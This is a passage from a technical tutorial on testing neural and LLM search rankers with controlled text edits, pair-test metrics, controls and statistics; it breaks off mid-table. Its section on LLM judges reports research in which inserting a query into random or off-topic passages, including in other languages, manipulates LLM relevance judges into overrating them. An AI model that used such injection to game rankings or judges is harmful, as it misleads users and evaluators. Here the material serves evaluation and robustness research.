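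Sometimes the correct response depends on what the search engine is used for. In *ABNIRML*, a set of tests for neural rankers, MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020) check whether a ranker prefers a passage that answers the query to one that merely repeats it. They note that this preference suits question answering but may be less desirable where many users are looking for a particular page. They therefore present their tests as descriptions of a ranker's behaviour rather than as scores of its quality.

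They also exclude paraphrases from their pair tests, which compare a ranker's scores for two texts under the same query. Each text is a paraphrase of the other, so there is no basis for choosing a preferred one. This is a problem only when the test checks which text scores higher. A tester who expects "keep" can measure the size of the score difference, regardless of direction, and paraphrases work well for that.

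### Retrieval axioms

For word-counting formulas, researchers wrote down expected responses as mathematics long before neural rankers arrived. Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, proposed six constraints that any reasonable scoring formula should satisfy. Later writers call them axioms. Write *c*(*w*,*d*) for the number of times word *w* occurs in document *d*, and *s*(*d*) for the document's score. For a one-word query *w* and two documents of equal length, the axiom TFC1 is

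$$c(w,d_1)>c(w,d_2)\;\Rightarrow\; s(d_1)>s(d_2).$$

All six translate readily into edits:

| Axiom | Edit | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | Replace another word with the query word | Raise |
| TFC2 | Do the same again | Raise, but by less |
| TDC | Replace a common query word with a rarer query word | Don't lower |
| LNC1 | Add a word that isn't in the query | Don't raise |
| LNC2 | Repeat the whole document | Don't lower |
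| TF-LNC | Add another occurrence of the query word | Raise |

(TFC1, TFC2 and TF-LNC assume a one-word query.)

One can check a formula against these constraints by algebra or by plugging in numbers. The fourteen-word xylitol document from the BM25 example scored 22.67. Adding any one word from outside the query lowers the score to 22.50, as LNC1 requires, and repeating the document once raises it to 24.41, which satisfies LNC2. But BM25 fails when more than half the collection contains a query word, because the word's rarity factor becomes negative and each further match reduces the score. Fang and colleagues predicted from this that BM25 would do relatively badly on wordy queries, which contain more such common words, and their experiments confirmed it.

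The six axioms were built for rankers that ignore word order. LNC1, for example, treats inserting "not" the same as inserting "Friday". Fang and colleagues also describe the axioms as necessary but not sufficient conditions, so a formula can satisfy all six and still rank badly.

Câmara and Hauff (2022), in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, tested whether a ranker built on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, satisfies such axioms. They used nine, including four of Fang's six essentially unchanged, a version of TDC, and later additions about synonyms and how close together the query words are. The axioms can't be checked algebraically for a network with 66 million parameters, so they searched real results for pairs of documents that met each axiom's conditions, which they loosened to allow longer queries and small differences in length. They found 119,690 cases for TFC1 alone.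 They then counted how often the ranker ordered the documents as the axiom requires.

DistilBERT mostly agreed with the axioms no more often than chance. It agreed with TFC1 in 61% of cases, LNC1 in 50%, and the three synonym axioms in 50% or 51%. Query likelihood, a word-counting formula, agreed with TFC1 in 99% of cases. Yet DistilBERT ranked documents much better, with an nDCG of 0.363 against 0.263 for query likelihood. Câmara and Hauff concluded that the existing axioms are not suitable for analysing BERT.

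Their check against human judgments explains part of this. In pairs where one document was known to be relevant, TFC1 gave the right order 91% of the time, but the axiom favouring query words close together did so only 18% of the time. A ranker that obeyed that second axiom on these documents would have performed worse. LNC2 is doubtful for another reason. DistilBERT almost never scored a repeated document as high as the original, which violates the axiom, but the repetition adds no information, and a reader might well agree with the lower score. Fang and colleagues had set redundancy aside when they stated the axiom.

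I would not conclude that query words have stopped mattering, though.

MacAvaney and colleagues ran a similar comparison on short passages of equal length, counting only score differences large enough to matter. BERT gave the higher score to the passage with more query words more often than to the other passage, by a margin of 54 percentage points. The margin for monoT5 was 52 points. On Câmara and Hauff's long web pages, the 61% for TFC1 amounts to a margin of 22 points.

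The survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022) describes later work that tried to explain neural rankings by combining many axioms. The explanations failed for pairs of documents with similar scores. This is another problem for testing small edits, because an original and its lightly edited copy will often have similar scores. The axioms are still useful for edits that add or remove query words, if the tester first asks whether a human would agree with the axiom in that case. For negations, numbers and paraphrases, the tester has to work out the expected response from the query and the text.

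### Making the edits

MacAvaney and colleagues distinguish three sources of test pairs. A tester can match existing documents that differ in one measured property, as Câmara and Hauff did, but real documents always differ in other ways. Editing a document controls the difference much better but may produce text that no one would publish. A tester can also borrow pairs that people wrote for another purpose. One dataset pairs sentences from English tests with corrections by fluent speakers, and another has formal and informal versions of posts from Yahoo Answers, where the original question can serve as the query.

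A script is the simplest tool for making edits. It can insert "not" after "is", multiply a number by a hundred or shuffle the words, and the tester knows exactly what changed.

Synonyms take more care to choose because ordinary word vectors place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as opposites do. For example, "toxic" and "harmless" both fit after "xylitol is". Counter-fitting corrects for this by adjusting the finished vectors with a dictionary's lists of synonyms and antonyms. It pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart while changing other distances as little as possible. The nearest neighbours of "toxic" should then be words like "poisonous". However, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so its nearest neighbours may be synonyms for the wrong sense.

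A tester can also generate edits by hiding a word and having a masked language model, such as BERT, propose replacements. These usually suit the grammar and context, but they can change the meaning. For example, both "poisonous" and "harmless" fit "xylitol is ___ to dogs". The method is therefore useful for generating fluent edits that change the meaning, but risky for edits meant to preserve it.

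Large language models can rewrite whole passages. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash put passages into the active or passive voice, shorten them or expand them. They then asked the same model whether each rewrite preserved the meaning and kept only those that passed. A model that checks its own rewrites may miss its habitual mistakes. Shortening is also a doubtful choice for an edit meant to preserve meaning, since a summary nearly always leaves something out.

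*Sentence Smith* (2025) gives the tester more control over the edit. A parser converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, the tester makes one change to the graph, such as adding a negation, and a generator turns the edited graph back into text. In manual checks, most outputs contained the intended change, but fluency was slightly reduced.

That loss of fluency might itself lower the new sentence's score, so the test needs a control edit. The tester can send the unchanged graph through the same generator and compare the negated sentence with that output instead of with the original. For a scripted negation, the control can be a harmless word in the same position: "xylitol is *still* toxic to dogs" against "xylitol is *not* toxic to dogs". Both are one word longer than the original, so any difference between their scores comes from the choice of word.

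### Why high similarity can't certify an edit

Nobody wants to read ten thousand edited sentences, so testers look for an automatic filter. A common choice is an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. The filter accepts an edit if the cosine similarity between the two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

exceeds some cut-off. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

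*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example where filtering edits by embedding similarity fails. Two long sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars differ only in that one says funding "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their similarity under the SONAR encoder is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98, so any cut-off that rejects the negation also rejects the harmless variation.

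This also happens with encoders other than SONAR. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), GTE-large placed a reference answer and its negation closer together than almost any other pair compared. The explanation in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) is that similarity mainly reflects topic, which a sentence and its negation share.

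Length makes it worse. Suppose an encoder simply averaged the vectors of a text's *n* words. Replacing one word would then move the average by

$$\frac{v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}}}{n},$$

so in a 100-word passage the change from "toxic" to "harmless" would shift the result by a hundredth of the distance between the two words. Modern encoders do something more complicated than averaging, but they still have to compress the whole passage into one vector.

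A carefully chosen cut-off can work for the edits it was designed for. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reports a study in which people judged texts altered by word substitutions, with 100 texts at each of five cut-offs from 0.95 to 0.99 and ten judgments per text. On average, they agreed that the meaning survived at 0.98. But those substitutions had already passed a separate test, which required the old and new words to have a similarity in meaning of at least 0.9. The result provides little evidence about inserted negations, which involve no substitution.

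A program that tries thousands of edits and keeps whichever moves the ranking most while passing the filter will tend to find the filter's mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses its title phrase for edits that the similarity model wrongly accepts. These filter errors look like failures of the ranker. A report should therefore give one success rate for edits that pass the automatic filter and another for those that human annotators also accept as having the same meaning, as *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) does. A large gap between the two rates means that much of the ranker's apparent weakness came from edits that changed the meaning.

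### Entailment models and human readers

An entailment model is a better filter for changes of meaning. It takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Running it in both directions separates several rows of the table:

- A paraphrase should imply the original, and the original should imply the paraphrase.
- A negation should contradict the original.
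- With an added off-topic sentence, the edited text should imply the original but not the other way round.

*Sentence Smith* uses an entailment model to confirm that an edit had its intended effect. Such a model can be wrong, and its output isn't meaningful for shuffled words, so a tester should have people check a sample of both the edits it accepts and those it rejects.

Human judgment remains the standard for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) proposes a six-level scale for these judgments. Level 0 means that the meanings are completely different or a sentence is meaningless, level 1 that the topic is the same but the meaning is different, and level 2 that some key information differs. The shuffled xylitol sentence would get 0, the negated one 1, and the one with the wrong dose perhaps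 2. None of the three preserves the original meaning, though an embedding model might score the last two as nearly perfect matches.

The readers should judge separately whether the texts state the same things and how relevant each text is to the query. They should make the first judgment preferably without the query, and the second while seeing only one version at a time. Relevance ratings alone would hide the 10 g error, and comparing what the texts state would not show whether a changed date matters to the user.

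People are not perfectly reliable at either task. Relevance assessors often disagree, and Alaofi and colleagues note that an assessor's standards change with the documents they have already seen. Evidence also suggests that matching words sway human judges. It helps to show different people the original and edited version from each pair, in random order, and to drop the pairs they can't agree on.

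### LLM judges and inserted query words

Large language models can label relevance far more cheaply, and by the usual measure some do it about as well as people. That measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects the observed rate of agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* for the rate *p<sub>e</sub>* expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Alaofi and colleagues compared nine models' relevance judgements with those of official TREC assessors on 4,222 passages. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the assessors on whether a passage was relevant in 79% of cases. GPT-4o labelled 32% of passages relevant and the assessors labelled 33%, so chance agreement would be 56% and κ is about 0.52. For the older GPT-4, κ is about 0.47 by the same calculation. Both values are in the range that earlier studies found between human judges.

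GPT-4's "relevant" labels, however, were correct only 56% of the time, compared with 92% for its "non-relevant" labels. The passages it wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly labelled non-relevant.

To test whether the query's words caused the mistakes, Alaofi and colleagues made a 100-word passage of random English words for each of 53 queries and inserted the query at a random position. Because the passages are nonsense, the correct label is always 0 and no human has to judge them. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt gave about 26% of them the top grade of 3. It made mistakes less often when the query's words were scattered separately or the prompt was longer. When the query was inserted into real passages that both GPT-4 and the assessors had rejected, mistakes were more frequent, but most were milder, with a grade of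 1 for "related". GPT-4o made these mistakes much less often, especially with random text.

The gap between 0.47 and 0.52 does not show this difference. Across all combinations of model and prompt, higher κ tended to go with smaller errors on the insertion tests (a correlation of −0.68), but there were enough exceptions that high agreement alone does not reliably indicate small errors.

An LLM judge may share a weakness with the ranker being tested. Suppose a tester adds the query "how much xylitol is toxic to dogs" to a page about car parks, and the judge wrongly labels the page relevant. The expected response becomes "raise", and a ranker that makes the same mistake passes the test.

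Later work confirms the weakness but finds that it varies by model. Yu and colleagues put one sentence at the start of non-relevant passages and had four small open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, grade the altered passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one inserted sentence answered the question without using its words, saying that "these orange cyprinids" get bigger throughout their lives. Another listed the query's words in a sentence about word grouping, and a third was simply the query. Gemma gave most passages containing the bare query a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were relatively resistant. Passages with the genuine answer usually got only a 1 or 2. Some of these low grades may be fair, because few people would call "orange cyprinids" a clear answer, and the experiment has no human grades of the altered passages for comparison.

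Switching between active and passive voice made little difference to the same models' labels, but shortening a passage consistently lowered them, even when the check had found the meaning intact. If summaries do lose details, some of those lower labels were correct.

Inserting a query into a passage makes models overrate the passage more often, even when the query is translated. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted queries in eight languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Vietnamese. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of overrating passages rose from 22% to 25–31%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 26% to 30–38%. A filter that asks a model to remove manipulative text caught planted instructions but generally left query words alone, because models don't classify them as an attack.

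In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) report contrary evidence. They had Llama-3.1-8B judge Wikipedia articles, then compared its relevance probabilities for non-relevant articles ranked in the top 100 with the articles' BM25 scores. The rank correlation was only 0.26 for one set of queries and 0.28 for the other, so they conclude that query words don't strongly drive the false positives. But most articles ranked that high probably matched the query's words fairly well, and a correlation tends to be weaker when the scores cover a narrow range. The insertion experiments are better evidence about cause because they vary the words directly. Still, Saha and colleagues' finding suggests that query words are far from the only reason a model overrates long articles.

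They also found that Llama accepted over 90% of the relevant articles and about 70% of the highly ranked non-relevant ones. GPT-4o-mini accepted under 20% of those non-relevant articles, but only 57% to 64% of the relevant ones. Llama was too generous and GPT-4o-mini too strict, so a tester can't apply the same correction for "LLM bias" to every judge.

Judges can also be unreliable when asked to compare two versions directly. When Yu and colleagues swapped the order of two passages, the models reversed their preference in 24% to 45% of pairs, often with over 95% confidence both times. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found in *LFQA-HP-1M* that LLM judges of long answers favour certain positions and longer texts, and that edits which preserve meaning can change their verdicts. A tester who uses comparisons should run each pair in both orders and discard any pair where the verdicts conflict.

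Most of these judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-4o's resistance shows how much a model can differ from its predecessor. It is therefore sensible to run the insertion test on a judge before trusting its labels. The test gives the judge random text with the query inserted, and any score above 0 is a mistake. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also recommends using the same judge, prompt and settings for every system under comparison, using several different models rather than one, and having people check a representative sample. For a pair test, that sample should include edits on which the judge and the ranker agree, because a mistake they share would appear only there.

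## Measuring the response

Once the edits are ready and the expected responses are recorded, the tester scores the original and edited versions of each document. If the score falls from 3.42 to 3.31, the tester still has to check whether that is a large change for this ranker, whether it changes the document's rank, and whether the score would have changed as much without the edit.

### Scores, positions and lists

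The usual measures are listed below, where *d* is the original document and *d*′ is the edited one. For measures that involve ranks, the tester replaces *d* with *d*′, keeps the same competitors, and sorts the documents again.

| Measure | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Score shift | *s*(*q*,*d*′) − *s*(*q*,*d*) | How did the ranker's output change? |
| Rank shift | Old position minus new position | How many places did the document gain? |
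| Success rate | Share of edits that move the document in the intended direction | How often does this kind of edit work? |
| Mean rank boost | Average number of places gained | How far does it move a document? |
| Success rate by starting rank | Success rate within bands of positions, such as 11–20 | Where in the list do documents move most easily? |
| Overlap of the top ten | Share of the old top ten still in the top ten | Does the user get the same documents? |
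| Kendall's τ | (Pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs | How much of the whole order survives? |
| Change in nDCG | nDCG after minus nDCG before | Did the list get better or worse? |

A score shift can show a response even when the ranking stays the same, but score units differ between rankers. A rank shift is easier to interpret but depends on how far apart the documents' scores are. A gain of 0.32 takes a document past six others if neighbouring scores are 0.05 apart, but may leave it where it was if they are 0.5 apart.

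Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, count an edit as successful if it promotes the document at all. If an edit lifts one document by 41 places and nine others by one place each, the success rate is 100% and the mean rank boost is 5, although nine of the ten documents hardly moved. Karmakar and colleagues also report success by starting rank, leaving out the top ten because those documents have little room to rise. For an edit that should lower a document, such as a negation, the tester would count falls instead, and the top ten would matter most.

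Kendall's τ is better suited to comparing whole lists than to testing a single document. A list of 100 documents contains 4,950 pairs, and even moving a document from last place to first reverses only 99 of them, which leaves τ at 0.96. nDCG can also stay the same after a large move, if a non-relevant document passes only other non-relevant documents.

### The pair-test score and the threshold δ

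Averaging raw score shifts gives weight to changes too small to reorder anything, and a few large shifts can dominate the result. MacAvaney and colleagues therefore reduce each pair in ABNIRML to one of three outcomes. For a query *q* and two documents *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, let Δ = *s*(*q*,*d*<sub>1</sub>) − *s*(*q*,*d*<sub>2</sub>). The effect is

$$\mathrm{eff}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if }\Delta>\delta\\ 0 & \text{if }-\delta\le\Delta\le\delta\\ -1 & \text{if }\Delta<-\delta\end{cases}$$

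and the score of the whole test is the average effect over its *n* pairs:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{eff}_i.$$

*S* runs from −1, where the ranker always prefers *d*<sub>2</sub>, to +1, where it always prefers *d*<sub>1</sub>.

The threshold δ is the smallest score difference that counts. To set it, MacAvaney and colleagues had each ranker score the top 100 BM25 results for the MS MARCO development questions. They took the ten highest-scoring passages for each question, computed the nine score gaps between neighbouring passages, and used the median gap over all questions. Since half the gaps are no larger than the median, a shift beyond δ should change the order at least half the time. Each ranker has its own δ, so results can be compared between rankers that score on different scales.

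Suppose a ranker has δ = 0.25 and ten pairs give these differences:

0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05, −0.6, 0.3, −0.2, 0.7, 0, −0.8

Four of the ten pairs exceed the threshold of 0.25, two are below −0.25 and four lie in between. Six pairs therefore moved by more than the threshold, but the score is (4 − 2) / 10 = 0.2, which looks like only a mild preference for *d*<sub>1</sub>.

Movements in opposite directions cancel in a signed average. In one of MacAvaney and colleagues' tests, a BERT-based ranker called EPIC had a signed average of only about +0.08, even though it raised 1,321 of 2,501 documents and lowered 1,129, moving 98% of them. In another test, EPIC's average was higher, at +0.19, even though only 38% of the pairs differed by more than δ.

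For paraphrases, where neither version should win, the sign is also arbitrary. Swapping the two texts in the pairs with differences 0.9 and 0.7 turns those differences negative and changes the score from 0.2 to −0.2, although the ranker has done nothing different. A better measure is the share of pairs that moved beyond δ in either direction:

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\mathrm{eff}_i|.$$

Here *M* is 0.6 whichever way round the tester labels the texts. For a ranker that should keep the score, lower is better.

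If *d*<sub>1</sub> is always the edited version, the sign could show that a ranker systematically favours, say, machine-written paraphrases. The most informative report gives all three shares, here 40% up, 40% unchanged and 20% down. If these ten edits were negations that should lower the score, the ranker responded correctly to only two.

### Rounded and missing scores

The method for setting δ assumes finely graded scores. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) tested models that return probabilities for fixed answers instead of text. On two test sets, one of these models, GPT-6 Luna, gave the 100 candidates for a query only four or five different scores. With five different scores, at most four of the nine gaps between neighbouring scores in the top ten can be above zero, so the median gap is zero. Every change of score would then count as an effect, and any change smaller than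 a rounding step would go undetected.

Tied scores also make rank shifts depend on the tie-breaking rule. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave equal scores to nearly half of its candidate pairs. When tied documents kept their input order, reordering the candidates changed the answer that another model produced from the top five in 20% of cases. With a tie-breaking rule that ignored input order, the rate was 9.4%. A report should therefore state its tie-breaking rule.

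Sometimes a test returns no score. In Gruber's tests, Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of the queries sent to Gemini Decision 1 because of words in the candidate documents, and often a single document was enough to trigger it. An edit that replaces "toxic" with "poisonous" might also trigger such a filter. The tester should count blocked requests separately, since a missing score doesn't show how the model judged the edit.

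### Controls

A value of 0.6 for *M* means little without knowing what other rankers, other edits or no edit at all would have produced.

Running BM25 on the same pairs shows how far keyword matching alone would move the documents. If replacing "xylitol" with "birch sugar" lowers both scores, the neural ranker may be reacting to the lost keyword, as older rankers do. If only the neural score changes, the neural ranker is reacting to something that BM25 doesn't measure. Each control ranker needs its own δ, calculated in the same way.

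A feature-based ranker is closer to what many search engines used before neural rankers. MacAvaney and colleagues included one from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, but could give it only its text-based features, not links or recency. With all its features, it might well have responded less to the changes. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared neural rankers with BM25, another word-counting formula and three feature-based models. The neural rankers were less robust in most cases, but some were more robust than the older rankers on two of the five tasks. Without the older rankers for comparison, any weakness could have seemed specific to neural rankers.

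Another control is a random edit of equal size. Karmakar and colleagues report that inserting one chosen word at the start of a passage raised the passage's rank in 44% to 57% of cases, depending on the ranker and the queries. They did not insert random words at the same place, so the figures don't show how much of the effect came from the choice of word.

The control must also have as many attempts as the method being tested. The strongest method in *One Word is Enough* tries 20 positions and keeps the best. If a random word had a 10% chance of promoting the passage at each position, and the positions were independent, at least one of the 20 insertions would succeed 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 88% of the time. Real positions are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a single random insertion would still be too weak a comparison.

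The last control is to run the ranker again without changing anything. A cross-encoder gives almost the same score each time, but many LLM rerankers choose their output words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), for example, a model ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, and later components check and explain the ranking. Removing a later component cannot affect the ranking, but the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points over 624 patients. This happened because each rerun called the ranking model again at a temperature of 0.3. A tester who compared two single runs could have wrongly attributed the whole difference to the missing component.

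Setting the temperature to zero may not remove all variation in the scores. Frohmann and colleagues read scores directly from the model's probabilities, without random sampling, and still got slightly different scores when they processed identical text in separate batches.

*E-GEO* (2025), a study of rewritten product listings, keeps the rewritten text identical across repeated runs and measures the ranking before and after the rewrite at each new temperature, so every rank improvement has its own baseline. A pair test can do the same, and can also compare repeated runs of the unedited document with one another. If 15% of those comparisons exceed δ, an *M* of 0.2 for a paraphrase is weak evidence that the ranker responded to the wording.

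### Candidate order in listwise rerankers

A listwise reranker can change a document's rank when only the order of the candidates in the prompt changes. The tester needs to measure this effect before editing any documents. Otherwise, the tester could mistake a change caused by the document's place in the prompt for a response to its wording.

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, separated the sources of variation in the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter reranker that judges documents in small batches. For each query, they chose one relevant document and had the reranker judge it 30 times under each of three conditions. With the same ten documents in the same order, the variance of the yes-or-no judgment was 0.062. Shuffling the order raised it to 0.103, and replacing the other nine documents as well raised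 it to 0.113. By this rough accounting, 55% of the total variance came from random sampling, 36% from the order and 9% from the choice of the other documents. Average accuracy was 27% or 28% in all three conditions, so it did not reflect these differences in variance.

Average ranking quality can be equally uninformative. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, shuffled the candidates for RankZephyr. Its nDCG@10 went from 0.693 to 0.696 on the 2019 TREC queries and from 0.712 to 0.707 on the 2020 ones, while the average over ten other collections fell from 0.511 to 0.498. In *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025), reversing the labels that identify documents in RankZephyr's prompt lowered its average over three test sets from 65.5 to 60.1 points.

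Frohmann and colleagues compared the lists themselves. They scored the same candidates in ten random orders and turned the average Kendall's τ between the resulting rankings into an index:

$$\tau\text{-PSI}=\frac{1-\bar\tau}{2}.$$

If there are no ties, the measure is the share of document pairs that two runs put in opposite orders. It was 0.298 for an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, so changing the input order reversed about 30% of the pairs. Five trained versions of the model had nDCG@10 scores that differed by at most 0.010. When a fixed cut-off decided which documents to keep, the sets kept under different input orders had a Jaccard index of 0.66 for one version and 0.84 for another. The Jaccard index is the number of documents the two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two top tens with nine documents in common have a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82, but a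 plain share of 0.9, so a report should specify which it uses.

Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, looked at the worst case. They trained eight open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to rank 25 films, books or fashion items for a user. In each list they picked a target that counted as non-relevant, tried 50 random orders of the candidates, and kept the one that ranked the target best. Their measure, promo@*k*, is the share of targets that normally rank outside the top *k* but enter it under the best order:

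$$\text{promo@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\bar r_i\ge k>r_i^{\text{best}}\right].$$

Here *r̄<sub>i</sub>* is the target's mean rank over all 50 orders, *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>best</sup> is its best rank, and ranks start at 0. Depending on the model, promo@5 was 0.10 to 0.15 for films, 0.23 to 0.39 for fashion and 0.43 to 0.57 for books. For books, reordering alone could move about half of the targets into the top five. Larger models were not consistently less vulnerable to reordering, and telling one model in five ways to ignore the order made no real difference.

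These figures are worst cases over 50 attempts. For the model that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely, promo@5 on films was 0.12 with 50 orders, 0.09 with ten and 0.02 with one. The models recommended products from a user's history rather than ranking documents for a query, so the percentages don't carry over to search.

In one of their smaller experiments, moving the target film to a favourable place in the prompt improved its rank by 1.86 positions on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description improved it by 0.33. If an edit to a document also changes its place in the prompt, the move could easily have a larger effect than the change in wording.

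Current models differ widely in how much the order of the candidates affects their rankings. Gruber shuffled 100 candidates per query on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Perplexity's Decider v1.2 fell from an nDCG@10 of 0.787 to 0.657, below BM25, while Gemini Decision 1 stayed level at 0.800 and 0.803. When Gruber gave Decider v1.2 each passage separately, so that order could not affect the result, it scored 0.800.

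To test an edit on a listwise reranker, the tester can put the candidate documents in perhaps ten random orders and run the reranker twice on each, once with the original document and once with the edited version in the same position. The average difference in rank between the paired runs estimates the effect of the edit, and the spread of the original's ranks shows how much movement comes from order alone. On a live engine, the edit may also change the order in which first-stage retrieval delivers the candidates. Any such change is a real effect on users, but it has to be measured in a separate run.

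### Statistical tests

A paired *t*-test checks whether an average difference could plausibly be chance. It divides the mean difference by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)/\sqrt{n}}.$$

The ten differences in the earlier example have a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.53, so *t* is 0.45, below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level with ten pairs. The ranker may still have responded to the edits, because the test concerns the average, and increases and decreases cancel here too. Comparing *M* for the paraphrases with *M* for a control edit or a repeated run tests whether the ranker is sensitive to paraphrasing.

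MacAvaney and colleagues applied the *t*-test to as many as 9,260 edited passages at a time, but these belonged to only 43 queries. Passages for the same query tend to respond alike, but the *t*-test treats them as independent. A standard correction divides the number of passages by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of passages per query and ρ is the correlation between their responses. With 215 passages per query and a correlation of only 0.1, 9,260 passages carry about as much information as 413 independent ones.

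A bootstrap over queries avoids the problem. Gruber draws the queries at random with replacement 5,000 times, recalculates the difference between two systems each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For a pair test, all of a query's pairs should enter or leave the sample together.

Testing many combinations produces false alarms. Eight rankers and ten kinds of edit make 80 tests, and if no edit had any effect, about four would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which MacAvaney and colleagues used, divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.000625. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/80, the next with 0.05/79 and so on, and stops at the first value above its threshold.

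*The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) shows how much correcting for multiple tests can matter. It compared seven language models with a simple baseline on film recommendations, and two were significantly worse before correction, with *p*-values of 0.006 and 0.032. Only the first result remained significant under Holm's method, which required the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/7 = 0.0071 and the next to be below 0.05/6 = 0.0083. When the correction covered all 21 tests on three datasets, the limit for the smallest *p*-value fell to 0.0024, and neither result remained significant.

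### What 43 or 54 queries can show

Gruber's shuffling test shows roughly how precisely the two TREC sets can measure a change. On their 97 queries, 43 from 2019 and 54 from 2020, Decider v1.3 lost 0.026 in nDCG@10, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.039. Because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, its margin of 0.013 on either side would grow to about 0.020 with 43 queries and 0.017 with 54. A test on the 43 queries would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.028, which is larger than the 0.016 gap between GPT-4o-mini and MiniLM on the 2019 queries in Ebrahimi and colleagues' benchmark. The intervals may be wider still for comparisons between two different rankers.

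Correcting for many comparisons further increases the number of queries required. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) finds that tests on few queries have almost no power to detect real differences, and that power falls further as the number of comparisons grows. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) puts the required number between 54 and 3,446 queries, depending on the settings of the calculation.

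Failure rates are uncertain too. If a tester tries one edit on each of 43 queries and the ranker fails on half, the 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%. If it never fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6.7%, because a ranker with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 43. With 54 queries, this upper limit falls to 5.4%. A small query set can therefore reveal a large, consistent fault but cannot show that a fault is rare.

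In very large samples, even tiny effects can be statistically significant. In one of MacAvaney and colleagues' tests, with 515,401 pairs, an average effect of 0.04 was significant, though few users would notice it. A report should give the effect size and its confidence interval as well as the *p*-value.

Many pair tests don't need the TREC sets. The advantage of those sets is their large number of relevance judgments, and a test of whether the score stays the same requires none. The tester can take queries from a larger collection, such as the 5,193 development queries that Wu and colleagues used from MS MARCO's document-ranking set. If a ranker passed one paraphrase test for every query, its failure rate on similar queries and edits would very likely be below 0.06%.

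## Testing ordinary edits: word order, added text and style

The threshold δ and the signed score *S* come from ABNIRML, which is also the broadest study of how rankers respond to everyday changes in a text. MacAvaney and colleagues ran its tests on eight rankers in 2020. Later researchers have repeated some of these tests on newer models and found partly different results.

### Eight rankers and three kinds of test

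The eight rankers run from word counting to large neural networks:

- BM25.
- The feature-based ranker from Semantic Scholar, trained on clicks.
- DocT5Query, which uses T5 to predict questions a document might answer, appends four of them to the document and scores the result with BM25.
- KNRM, which compares the word vectors of query and document without regard to order.
- C-KNRM, which does the same for phrases of up to three words.
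- EPIC, which runs query and document through BERT separately and assigns an importance to every word in the vocabulary.
- A BERT cross-encoder.
- monoT5, listed below as T5.

Most of the test passages come from the 2019 TREC set, where assessors graded 7% as highly relevant, 19% as relevant, 17% as merely on topic and 56% as non-relevant.

Neural rankers can detect differences in relevance that keyword matching misses. One of the "measure and match" tests, which use existing passages, compared pairs of passages that contained each query word equally often but had different relevance grades. At ranking the more relevant passage higher, BM25 did no better than guessing (−0.03), while BERT scored +0.34 and T5 +0.41. Newer models also rank documents differently from BM25. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) compared three LLM rankers with BM25 on clusters of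 news articles and found a Kendall's τ between 0.19 and 0.41, which means they agreed with BM25 on the order of about 60% to 70% of document pairs, where chance would give 50%.

"Textual manipulation" tests edit the passage itself. In the results below, a positive score means the ranker tended to score the edited version higher. Every nonzero score except EPIC's −0.19 is significant by a *t*-test.

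| Edit | BM25 | Feature-based | EPIC | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
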